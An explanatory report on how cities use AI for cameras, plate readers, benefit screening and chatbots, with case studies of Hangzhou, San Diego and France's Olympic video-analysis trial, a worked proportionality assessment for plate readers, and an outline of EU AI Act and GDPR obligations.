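# AI systems in smart cities: surveillance, data security, energy use and environmental footprint

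## What a city AI system consists of and where the concerns arise

A smart city is a city that runs services with networked sensors, shared data and software. Most of these services are old ones, such as traffic control, policing, street repairs, welfare payments and the telephone line for complaints. Artificial intelligence (AI) is used where software has to interpret sensor data or files, for instance to read a number plate in a video frame, estimate which benefit claim deserves a second look, or answer a resident's question in ordinary language. *Edge Computing for IoT-Enabled Smart Cities* (Gazis, Vavouras and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technical literature, points out that a smart city needs software as well as sensors, because the sensors' different data formats have to be brought together before anyone can use the data.

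Some planners find this too technical. According to UN Geneva's *Building the smart city*, Dmitry Maryasin of the UN Economic Commission for Europe argued that "smart" can simply mean good planning, such as greening a city or converting highways into public space. He may well be right about cities, but worries about surveillance, data security and energy use come from the technology rather than from projects like these.

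A city AI system consists of the sensors, computers, network, software, model and staff that a city uses to carry out a task with AI. A contract or council vote may cover only one part, such as the cameras or a software licence, while the harm or cost arises in another part that nobody discussed.

### The main uses

The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), a survey report on English councils, divides AI into four types. Perceptive AI interprets images, sound or other sensor readings. Predictive AI estimates an outcome for a person or a case. Generative AI produces text or pictures, and simulation AI imitates a real system, such as a street network.

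A licence plate reader (often abbreviated ALPR) is a camera with software that records each passing plate with the time and place. The software can compare these readings with a "hot list" of wanted plates or people. Live facial recognition similarly compares people's faces with a watchlist as they pass. Police can also search for a face after the event. In New York, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), an investigator submits a still image of an unknown person, software compares it with arrest and parole photographs, and trained staff review the possible matches. Only the submitted face goes through that search, whereas a live system scans everyone who walks by.

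Adaptive traffic signals use cameras or road sensors to count vehicles, and software adjusts the length of the green light. This task requires only counts, but a camera can often supply identities as well. New York's noise cameras, for example, record loud vehicles so that staff can decide whether to issue a summons, and the software also "tries" to read the plates, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026).

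Benefit screening systems make predictions from files instead of camera footage. In 2017 Rotterdam introduced a model that scored welfare recipients for their likelihood of fraud. According to Nspirement, it flagged people who were female, young, had children and spoke little Dutch as high risk, and the city suspended it in 2021 after an external ethics review. Chatbots respond when a resident contacts them. New York's youth department runs one that gives preset answers to about 2,100 requests a day. The city's more ambitious MyCity chatbot used an OpenAI model to compose its answers, and the city shut it down in February 2026.

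These examples from New York are public because the city must publish a yearly algorithm register, which lists the algorithms it uses with their purpose and data. The number of reported tools rose from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022 to 86 at 19 agencies in 2025, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Some of that growth may reflect better reporting, since a record 58 agencies took part in the latest round. The register covers only tools that use machine learning or similar analysis, help to make decisions and materially affect the public. The police department's three entries are for facial recognition, finding patterns among crimes, and gunshot detection. Plate readers do not appear, so residents cannot tell from the register whether the police use them.

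### From the camera to the stored record

An image of a car on a main road starts at the sensor, a camera that usually belongs to the transport department or the police, and sometimes to a business that shares its feed. Surveillance is a concern from this point on, because the camera captures every driver and pedestrian in view, not only the person someone is looking for. Hardware waste is also a concern. Making, transporting and disposing of the camera emits greenhouse gases, known as embodied emissions, however little electricity the camera uses.

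The image may go first to an edge computer, a small computer in or near the sensor that analyses data on the spot instead of sending all of it to a data centre. Gazis and colleagues explain that central computing alone does not suit tasks that need an immediate response. Edge computing can also help privacy if the computer sends on only a plate number or a count and deletes the picture. However, it requires more hardware in more places. Edge computers in street cabinets use electricity day and night, need software updates and wear out. The city may own the computer while the supplier controls what runs on it.

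The result travels onward over a fibre line or mobile connection owned by the city or a telecoms company. Each connection adds to the attack surface, the points where an outsider could get into the system. Aytaj Khalafli of Azerbaijan's state cybersecurity agency told UN Geneva that transport systems have already faced cyber incidents.

The data platform collects the feeds and makes them searchable. It may be a supplier's product running on a cloud company's servers, in which case the city, the supplier and the cloud company all have some control over the data. *Surveillance or Safety?* (Rodas, Campo and Birch, 2025) describes control rooms where operators follow one person across the views of hundreds or thousands of cameras. A single sighting places a car on a road at a certain minute, but Gazis and colleagues observe that records of presence reveal behaviour once they include duration,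 repetition and route, and the platform combines all three. The servers also need electricity and cooling, which add to the system's operational emissions, the greenhouse gases from the electricity it uses while running.

The model is software that has learned from examples to recognise something. It may run on the platform or earlier, on the edge computer, so the physical order of the chain varies. It often comes from a supplier that keeps secret how it was built. New York's inventory lists the training data for facial recognition, gunshot detection and Fusus, a system that raises alerts from camera feeds, as "proprietary to the vendor". A city in that position cannot inspect the training data. It can only test how well the model works on its own streets, and for whom it works badly.

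If the plate matches an entry on the hot list, the platform sends an alert. Rodas and colleagues describe a tiered system in which staff immediately receive the video and location of a detected weapon or watchlist match, an operator reviews prolonged loitering, and minor matters go into a log. New York's Fusus sends emails to groups that operations and emergency staff monitor. Whoever sets the alert thresholds determines how many false alarms staff receive.

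A person then acts on the alert, such as an officer who stops the car or a caseworker who opens a benefits investigation. These people normally work for the city or the police, and this is the step where an error first harms a resident. Some systems add a check before it. In New York's gunshot detection system, acoustic experts examine a suspected shot before anyone sends a notification. Operators can also mark alerts as right or wrong. If those marks are used to refine the model, city staff may be improving a product that the city does not own.

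The last part of the system is the stored record, which the city keeps for a set retention period before deleting it. A longer retention period raises the chance of a breach and of function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one it was approved for. Ownership is also least clear at this stage. Rodas and colleagues report that New York's police department hired a private company to analyse arrest records, parking tickets and licence plates. When the department ended the contract, the company refused to hand over the data and claimed its analysis as intellectual property. In 2022, the department's inspector general warned that outside owners of some police tools might own, share and sell the data, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. Reliance on outside suppliers is common. The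 Local Government Association found that 68 percent of the English councils using or exploring AI were paying outside suppliers or in the process of procuring from them.

### Hangzhou's City Brain

City Brain, in Hangzhou, China, joins many such chains on one platform. Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, launched it in 2016 with nearly twenty institutions and companies and the support of the city government. It began with traffic in a single district, where its software analysed camera feeds and adjusted the signals.

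*Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original aim more broadly, as a remedy for the excessive and ineffective use of urban resources. Wang hopes for a city that runs on ten percent of the resources it needs today, but that figure is an aspiration, not a measurement. UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, published the work, but Wang, its principal author, started City Brain.

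Later additions have less and less to do with traffic lights. They include a citywide parking platform, a 30-second check-in for tourists and a local ordinance on the use of City Brain in government. In June 2020 Alibaba announced a "version 3.0" of its product for transport, medical treatment, insurance for the elderly and public services, according to *Intelligent platform helps Chinese cities go digital* (2020). The city gave the same number to a different release on 31 March 2025, which added the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1. China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) lists a virtual police officer who guides residents through household registration, an assistant for medical insurance, and a mental-health adviser with 1.8 million users. Another tool had monitored 1,743 geological survey projects and issued 2,434 risk alerts. These figures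 come from a promoter of the system and don't show how many of the alerts were right or whether the mental-health adviser helped its users.

Not all of this is function creep. Hangzhou announced the additions openly, and a parking service needs much less scrutiny than a police service. But an integrated platform makes new uses easier to add. The cameras, network and archive already exist, so a new purpose may need only new software, with no new equipment for the public to notice.

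### How many cities use AI

In an online survey by the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights (CC4DR), a network of cities, 52 percent of cities reported using AI, another 32 percent planned to, 88 percent rated ethics as very or absolutely important, and only 31 percent had a formal ethics review. Representatives of Toronto and New York ran the survey in May and June 2024, and a University of Pennsylvania report repeated the results in 2025 with credit to the coalition. The figures have circulated as the university's own survey. In *AI surveillance is already here. Urban governance isn't*, an opinion piece of August 2026, Birch and Rodas presented them as findings of their own research with the university.

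The survey's small sample is a more serious problem. Twenty-nine city representatives responded, and 13 finished. Twenty-five answered the question about use, so 52 percent means 13 cities and 32 percent means eight. Sixteen answered the question about the importance of ethics, so 88 percent means 14 cities, and the 31 percent with a review must be four or five. CC4DR sent the survey mainly to its own network of cities, which already care about digital rights, so ethics reviews are probably rarer elsewhere. CC4DR cautioned that the results do not generalise.

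The survey also covered AI of every kind, including forecasts of demand for public swimming pools, so it does not support the claim in the summary above the opinion piece that four out of five cities deploy AI surveillance tools or plan to. Even the 52 percent figure for AI in general is doubtful, because 76 percent said yes when asked specifically about generative AI.

Birch and Rodas also wrote that nine in ten mayors want AI in city management while only 2 percent actively deploy it. Set beside the 52 percent, this looks like a contradiction, or like astonishing growth. It is neither. The 2 percent goes back to Bloomberg Philanthropies (2023), whose survey concerned generative AI alone, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. One city out of 53 was implementing it; 72 percent were exploring, testing or implementing it. A city that had read number plates with AI for a decade, but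 had no chatbot in service, would have counted as a non-user. (The "nine in ten" does not fit either. In Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mayors are interested in generative AI, but adoption rates remain low*, 78 percent of 80 mayors were interested, and 96 percent is the figure for city staff.)

The English survey is more useful because it separates the types of AI. A third of councils responded between December 2024 and February 2025, and 95 percent of those were using or exploring AI. The share was 83 percent for generative AI, 28 percent for perceptive AI (the type that includes cameras and plate readers) and 20 percent for predictive AI. Local leaders in Wisconsin described a similar pattern in WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026). There, 49 percent use AI occasionally and 16 percent frequently, mostly for office work such as drafting emails, and just 2 percent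 apply it to large and complex problems. Text generators are becoming ordinary office tools, while far fewer councils report systems that watch or score people. An inventory of the systems a particular city runs is more informative about that city than these percentages.

### The example city and the order of tasks

The estimates of electricity use and waste are based on an invented city with 500,000 residents, 1,000 cameras, 100 edge computers and a small server room. It has one camera for every 500 residents and one edge computer for every ten cameras. The city replaces its equipment every five years, so if it spreads the replacements evenly, it disposes of 200 cameras and 20 edge computers a year. Officials elsewhere can substitute their own numbers. The example excludes data centres that serve users far beyond the city.

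The order of tasks matters because the early ones can end a project before the city has spent much. The city first decides whether it has good grounds for the surveillance, then checks what the law forbids and requires. If the system passes both checks, the city must test it for accuracy and fairness before an alert can send an officer to someone's door. It then sets rules on who keeps, searches and shares the data, and secures the cameras, signals and networks. Next, it estimates the electricity use, measures the wider environmental footprint and checks any savings the supplier has promised, preferably while it can still negotiate the number of cameras. A proposal to host a data centre needs a separate decision. Councils and residents need control throughout, including the power to switch off a failing system.

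## Deciding whether the surveillance is justified

A police officer watching a street sees a few dozen people at a time, forgets most of them by evening, and cannot look up where any of them were last March. A camera network keeps records that staff can search and link from one camera to the next. Analysis software can also examine all of the footage, when staff could watch only a small fraction of it. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial of such software.

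People on the street cannot opt out of the analysis. The decree behind the French trial removed the right to object to it. Passengers could still ask for footage of themselves, but staff had to find each person by hand from details such as time, place and clothing, then mask everyone else. SNCF met three of the 11 requests it received.

The usual defence of street surveillance, that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in a public street, justifies a single glance much better than a record of everywhere a car went in a year, because no passer-by could have compiled that record. The argument appears in the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2024) on streetlight cameras that record around the clock.

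### Why "anonymised" movement data rarely are

Cities and suppliers may answer that they have anonymised the data, often by replacing each name or plate with a code. In *Unique in the Crowd*, De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) measured how much this protects people, using fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with locations recorded by hour and phone antenna. Four points of time and place were enough to single out 95 percent of the people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only with about the one-tenth power of the resolution. If uniqueness is simply proportional to that power, data ten times as coarse reduce it by about a fifth.

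Someone who has singled out a person in the data can name them only by comparing the data with a few known sightings, such as geotagged posts or a neighbour's knowledge of when a car leaves and where it parks.

Critics objected that 1.5 million people is a small dataset, and that more people would share the same pattern in a larger one. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on real records. It predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of a million people, but the true figure was about 70 percent. The method is inaccurate because it assumes that everyone who is not unique shares their pattern with exactly one other person. Their own model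 estimates that four points would single out 93 percent of 60 million people, with a lower bound of 22 percent. The lower bound is safer to quote because it rests on fewer assumptions, and it is still far above the 5 percent that the UN's humanitarian data centre accepts. However, de Montjoye also worked on the study of 1.5 million people, so the 2021 paper is not an independent check. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, which used phone data from Shenzhen, gives a somewhat lower figure of nearly 75 percent for four points.

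Actual attacks have been less successful than these numbers suggest. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey, describes a test of seven leading algorithms in which the best matched only 20 percent of traces to the right person. The same researchers who ran the test then devised attacks that did 17 percent better. Uniqueness is therefore closer to an upper limit on the risk than to a forecast, and how near an attacker gets to that limit depends on what else the attacker knows.

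That should not reassure a city, because it cannot recall data once it has released them. The publishers of *YJMob100K*, a dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan, concealed the city and the dates, and rounded positions to 500-metre squares and times to half-hours. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), researchers recovered the real places and dates, but for ethical reasons did not link the traces to named people. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how outsiders reversed the coded taxi numbers in New York's published taxi records. Paparazzi photographs that showed the cabs then made it possible to track celebrities' journeys.

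The 95 percent figure comes from phones and does not apply directly to plate readers, which stand at fixed points. They record far less about a driver who passes two of them a week than about a commuter who passes ten every morning. A city should still treat coded plate records as personal data. Hourly counts are enough to show planners how busy a road is, so nobody needs to give them records of individual journeys.

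### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016 San Diego's council approved a US$30 million streetlight project, and in 2017 the city began installing 3,200 lights with cameras and sensors. According to Cities Today, the stated aims were to save money and energy and to manage parking and traffic better. The project director stressed to reporters that the cameras were not capturing video at the time. Tech Policy Press reports that the council approved the deal without asking what the technology could watch or how the city would manage the data. Councillors could have learned from the contract that the lights were likely to carry video cameras. The contract also gave the supplier ownership of all "processed data".

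Vice reports that the police found out about the video function nearly two years after the approval. The public seems to have learned of it through a murder investigation in 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* (2019) reports that by August 2019 the police were using the footage more often, while privacy groups warned of hacking and internal abuse.

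This is a clear case of function creep, and apparently nobody broke a rule. A campaigner told CBS 8 that there were no rules at all. Solving a murder is arguably a better reason to have a camera than counting parked cars, but the council had never weighed police use of the cameras, so it had set no limits on who could watch the footage or for which crimes.

Residents formed the Trust SD Coalition, and Voice of San Diego (2020) credits the activists with keeping attention on the issue and finding allies on the council. In September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras and sensors turned off until the city had an ordinance. The final version, from 2022, requires community meetings, a use policy and an impact report, followed by a review by a new Privacy Advisory Board and a council vote.

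In 2023 the police asked for cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights. Lara (2023), in *The San Diego Police Department's Response to the Privacy Advisory Board's Questions*, replied to the board for the police in May, and answered more questions in June. The council approved the plan that August over the objections of many activists who had fought the first network, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). The ordinance thus made the council choose police cameras openly, but did not keep them off the streetlights. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025) rules out collecting data on direction of travel and on stationary vehicles, although such data were a main reason for buying the first network.

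### The test, step by step

Lawyers call the test that San Diego skipped in 2016 "necessity and proportionality". Surveillance is necessary if it achieves its purpose and nothing less intrusive would do so. It is proportionate if the gain is worth the harm. Officials can apply this test in five steps.

The city begins by writing down a purpose specific enough to show whether the system has failed. "Recover more stolen cars" works because the city can count the cars recovered, while "public safety" is useless because any result is compatible with it.

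The next step is to look for evidence that this kind of system serves this purpose. The best evidence compares similar places with and without it. A supplier's list of successful cases shows only that the system can work.

Officials then look for less intrusive ways to get the same result. A road sensor that counts axles can time a traffic signal without filming anyone. Better locks and lighting may prevent some car thefts. The most useful alternative is often a smaller version of the same system that has fewer cameras or deletes data sooner.

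They weigh harm against benefit only after that. The order matters because, if a cheaper measure would deliver most of the benefit, the city should credit the surveillance only with the benefit it adds. The city should also count the harm to everyone the system records, not just the people it catches.

Last, the city writes the limits into a binding document that states the permitted uses, the authorised staff, the retention period and the date permission ends. If a proposal fails any step, the city has to narrow or drop it.

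### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

France tried to gather evidence for the second step publicly. A law of May 2023, passed for the 2024 Olympics, allowed software to analyse live video at large sporting, recreational and cultural events but prohibited facial recognition and other biometric identification. The software looked for eight kinds of situation and alerted staff, who decided what to do. The operators taking part were the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

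The counts below come from the Comité d'évaluation. The RATP figures cover the Olympics, the Paris police figures cover the Paralympics, and the SNCF figures cover its six events.

| Detection | Operators' results | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | RATP: 1,222 right, 324 wrong. SNCF: 660 right, 233 wrong | Satisfactory, and among the most useful |
| Movement in a forbidden direction | Paris police: 21 alerts, none wrong | Satisfactory, and among the most useful |
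| Crowd density | RATP: 305 right, 41 wrong. Paris police: 401 alerts, 42 wrong | Satisfactory, but of limited use so far |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police: 2 alerts, none wrong | Too few cases to judge |
| Abandoned objects | RATP: 42 right, 151 wrong. SNCF: 206 right, 423 wrong | Very uneven |
| Firearms | Cannes: many false alarms, fewer in later tests | Uneven |
| Fire | Paris police: 7 alerts, 3 wrong | Very unsatisfactory |
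| Person on the ground after a fall | Cannes: software took the pavement for a person | Very unsatisfactory |

The pattern makes sense because crossing a line on a platform is easy to define, whereas a bag is "abandoned" only if its owner has left it, and the software could not identify owners. It mistook benches, bins and puddles for luggage, and sometimes made the same mistake with people who were sitting still, including homeless people. The fire detector reacted to headlights and to the setting sun on fountains.

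Correct alerts were rarely useful. During the Olympics, RATP received 1,569 correct alerts, and staff passed 14 of them to the command post. Of the 102 objects that SNCF's software correctly flagged in the same weeks, 81 were cleaning equipment. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them and never sent anyone out. The city made its only check on the ground later, at the Christmas market, where a suspected weapon turned out to be a blunt katana from a fairground stall.

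Very few interventions depended on the software. The committee counted one for the Paris police and seven for SNCF, including those before the Games. RATP also had some. The committee judged the software's operational value "limited but real". It was limited partly because the Olympic sites were already full of police. The software helped most at Vaires-sur-Marne, a large, thinly patrolled site where officers could still arrive in time. SNCF left it switched off in stations where nobody could have reached the tracks quickly enough, which is a good rule for any city considering buying alerts.

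The trial had serious gaps as an experiment. Operators could hardly measure what the software missed. Some set the thresholds so high that almost nothing triggered an alert, and the Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics. The committee concluded that the trial could not show whether AI video analysis is worthwhile in general. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. It saw a case for prolonging the trial, partly because all four operators liked the system.

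The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament extended it through a bill on transport security, but according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025), the Constitutional Council ruled in April that the extension was unrelated to the bill. The government then put an extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the extension, but it failed, and the trial was extended to 2027. In July 2026, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) moved the end date to 31 December 2030 as part of a public-order law known as RIPOST. The Constitutional Council upheld most of that law in August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

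The government told the Assemblée nationale that the renewal strictly maintained the original purposes. But La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) points out that the software may now also run around public buildings and venues that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Permission lasts up to three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net has opposed the technology from the start, but these terms support its worry that the surveillance could become nearly permanent. The trial's inconclusive results were a reason to run a better one, with a comparison group and a fixed end, but France extended and widened the existing trial instead.

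The same law extends the retention of plate-reader data to one year, lets the authorities consult the history outside a judicial investigation, and gives intelligence services access. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes this access as in effect a new intelligence technique. A French city that installed readers to find stolen cars may therefore end up supplying data to intelligence services without having decided to.

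### What cameras and plate readers do for safety

The case for surveillance is serious. A plate reader can find a stolen car before it is stripped for parts. Police can also add a missing person's car to the hot list, and finding someone who is confused or suicidal an hour sooner may matter a great deal. Crowd software could warn of a crush before the people inside it can raise the alarm, and the French committee considered that use relevant even though no such emergency arose.

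The research on ordinary cameras is fairly good. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled forty years of evaluations and found about 13 percent less crime in places with cameras than in comparable places without them. The effect was largest and most consistent in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes in which staff actively watched the screens did better than schemes that only recorded. This is probably the best argument for analysis software, which is meant to provide active watching at a scale no staff could manage. The French results suggest that the software works for a few simple tasks so far.

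Cameras also help to solve crimes. Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, examined about 250,000 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had footage in 45 percent of cases and found it useful in 29 percent. Railways have far more cameras than most streets, so a city should expect footage to help in a smaller share of cases.

The evidence that plate readers deter crime is weaker. Lum and colleagues (2011) ran a randomised experiment in two neighbouring jurisdictions in Virginia, sending patrol cars with plate readers to some crime hot spots and not to others. They found no reduction in crime. The experiment used only a few mobile readers, so it doesn't show what a dense fixed network would do. A city that wants plate readers for recovering cars or solving cases should give that as its reason, and not promise less crime.

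### Chilled behaviour and unequal placement

Surveillance has a chilling effect when people give up lawful activities, such as attending a protest or visiting a clinic, because someone may be watching. The Comité d'évaluation looked for signs that the French trial had discouraged people from moving about and found none. In a survey it commissioned, a large majority of respondents said news of the software had not affected their travel. This was a weak test because people do not avoid cameras they have not noticed, and the committee thought the public was poorly informed about the trial. Most people with an Olympic ticket would also have gone even if they objected to the cameras.

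Evidence from the internet is clearer. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after the revelations about US online surveillance in June 2013. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, so some people do change harmless behaviour when they learn they may be watched. It is still unknown how many people would stay away from a mosque or a union meeting because of a camera outside.

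Surveys that find little public concern about surveillance are also hard to interpret. CNIL, the French data protection authority, has warned that trials can accustom people to intrusive technology. If CNIL is right, people may report little concern because they are used to being monitored, even if they haven't consented to it.

The harm falls unevenly because cameras cover only particular places. Monica Montgomery-Steppe, a San Diego council member, told CBS 8 that the United States has a history of watching low-income communities more than others. Recorded crime partly reflects where police already look, and more cameras will find more offences there, which weakens the argument police may make that they put cameras where the crime is. The French committee found no discriminatory placement in the trial, but it saw how easily this could happen, since the choice of one metro station over another,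 or of a single stand in a stadium, also determines who is watched. A city can check for this by comparing the camera map with a map of income and ethnicity before it approves the sites.

### An impact assessment for plate readers

An impact assessment records the answers to the five steps before the city buys anything. Some laws require one, but it is worth doing even when the law doesn't, because it gives councillors a specific proposal they can reject. Suppose the police in the example city of 500,000 residents want plate-reading software on 100 of its 1,000 cameras, and 5,000 vehicles pass each of those cameras a day. Thieves take 1,000 cars a year, and the police expect the software to help them recover 100 that they otherwise wouldn't. All these figures are illustrative assumptions, and the expected number of recoveries is the least certain.

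| Step | Entry for the example city |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recover stolen cars; find missing people at risk. No other use |
| Evidence | Plausible for recovering cars; no good evidence of deterrence. The city needs its own trial |
| Alternatives | Readers on 20 cameras at the main exits, with an expected 70 extra recoveries |
| Harm and benefit | 100 cameras: 182.5 million readings a year. 20 cameras: 36.5 million |
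| Limits | Deletion of non-matching readings after 24 hours; access for named, trained staff; public map of sites; permission ends after one year |
| Decision | Approve 20 cameras for a one-year trial; refuse the other 80 |

Whether the surveillance is justified depends on how it compares with the alternatives. With 20 cameras, the city makes about 520,000 readings for each extra car it recovers. The other 80 cameras would add 146 million readings and recover 30 more cars, or nearly 4.9 million readings per car. Councillors may disagree about how much tracking a recovered car justifies, but the additional 80 cameras would involve over nine times as much tracking per car as the first 20. The decision also has to account for drivers whom officers stop because of a wrong alert.

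The city should justify the retention period separately. With 100 cameras, the police would hold 500,000 readings if they deleted them after a day, 15 million after a month, and 182.5 million under the new French limit of one year. If they deleted readings after a day, they could still use last night's to look for a car reported stolen this morning, but a detective who started investigating a murder a week later would have no readings from the day it happened. If the city wants to help that detective, it should add murder investigations to the stated purposes and assess them separately, with longer retention and stricter access, rather than keep every reading in case it proves useful.

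San Diego's documents are a useful model for the format of an assessment. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2024) on plate readers states that a list of locations will be public and that cameras may move to another pole if trees or hills get in the way. But its section on impact opens with an assurance that the use policy safeguards civil liberties. An assessor should first identify who could be harmed and how, then ask whether the policy prevents that harm.

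The one-year trial needs a comparison, which could come from switching on ten of the 20 sites six months before the rest. It also needs officers who are free to respond, and a count of the cars that police found only because of a reader. It would be an early sign of trouble if staff searched the data for reasons outside the two purposes, or if someone asked to keep the data longer before anyone had evaluated the first results. If the police later want to look for unpaid fines or share the readings with another agency, they have to start again from the first line of the table.

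## Checking what the law forbids and requires

Surveillance can be illegal even when a city has good reasons for it. The city's lawyers need to establish, preferably before the city writes a tender, whether the law prohibits the use, whether it classes the use as high-risk, what the city must do before switching the system on, and who can challenge it afterwards. The answers depend more on how the system is used than on the product itself. In the European Union, for example, police may be able to use the same face-matching software to find a missing child but not to find a shoplifter.

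### The EU's ban on live facial recognition

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, binds the "providers" who develop AI systems and the "deployers" who use them. A city is normally a deployer. It also becomes a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited "real-time remote biometric identification" for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The amended text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines these terms. Identification is remote if software identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. It still counts as real-time after a short delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by delaying the video for a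 minute. Privately owned places count as publicly accessible if people in general can go in. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing mobile facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people.

Three exceptions apply, each limited to what is strictly necessary. Police may search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in a serious crime, which according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* must be on a list annexed to the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery but not ordinary theft.

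Police also need permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, they may start without it only if the case is too urgent to ask first. They must then apply within 24 hours, and if permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The exceptions exist only in countries that have written them into national law, so a mayor or police chief cannot invoke them alone.

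The ban does not cover plate readers, because a number plate is not biometric data. It also does not cover facial recognition for purposes other than law enforcement, such as admitting pupils to a school, but data protection law can be just as strict about those uses. In 2020 an administrative court in Marseille annulled a trial of facial recognition gates at two secondary schools, partly because the pupils could not freely consent.

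### Which city systems are high-risk

If the Act permits a system but classes it as high-risk, the provider has to test and document it and the deployer has to supervise it. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Its biometrics section covers all remote identification, including searches of recorded as well as live footage. Its public services section covers software that helps authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, or whose benefits to reduce or reclaim. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model would probably fall under this section if the city introduced it today.

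The policing entries include tools that assess a person's risk of offending or the reliability of evidence, but they do not mention plate readers. A plate reader that only compares plates with a hot list is therefore probably not high-risk, although it may record far more people than a benefits model scores.

Traffic signals are harder to classify. The Act lists "safety components" in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, has narrowed that term. Its preamble excludes software that the provider intends solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, and a supplier could argue that this covers adaptive signals because they only shorten queues. However, the new definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. A failure will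 cause queues if the software can only change the length of a green light and a separate controller prevents two conflicting greens. If the software can override that controller, a failure could cause collisions, and the city should treat the system as high-risk regardless of the purpose the supplier states.

### The assessment in Article 27 and the new dates

Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it deploys most high-risk systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* notes that the duty covers everything in Annex III except critical infrastructure, so a city needs this assessment for a benefits model but not for a traffic safety system. The city has to describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will supervise it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including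 how people can complain. It must then notify the national supervisory authority of the results. Most of this overlaps with the impact assessment a city should make anyway, so one well-organised document can cover both.

This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline for Annex III systems, and postponed that deadline by sixteen months. The official reason was that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates.

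| Date | What applies to a city's systems |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5, including live facial recognition by police |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Generators already on the market before August 2026 must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III: biometrics, benefits, policing, critical infrastructure |
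| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

If a supplier puts a benefits model on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the new duties may not apply to it until 2030. A city that buys one now should write the 2027 duties into the contract, because it will have little leverage to demand test results and documentation later.

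### What data protection law already requires

EU data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, and the delay does not affect it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most city services, while a separate directive governs the police. Under the GDPR, a city needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for collecting personal data. It may collect only what that purpose requires and must delete the data once it is no longer needed. It must also tell people how it uses their data, answer their requests for access, and sign a contract with any supplier that handles the data on its behalf. If a breach puts people at risk, the city has 72 hours to notify the regulator.

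A city must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area. If the assessment shows a high risk that the city cannot reduce, the city must consult the regulator. The directive permits police to use biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. Having a caseworker sign every letter therefore gives a city little protection if the caseworker nearly always follows a fraud score.

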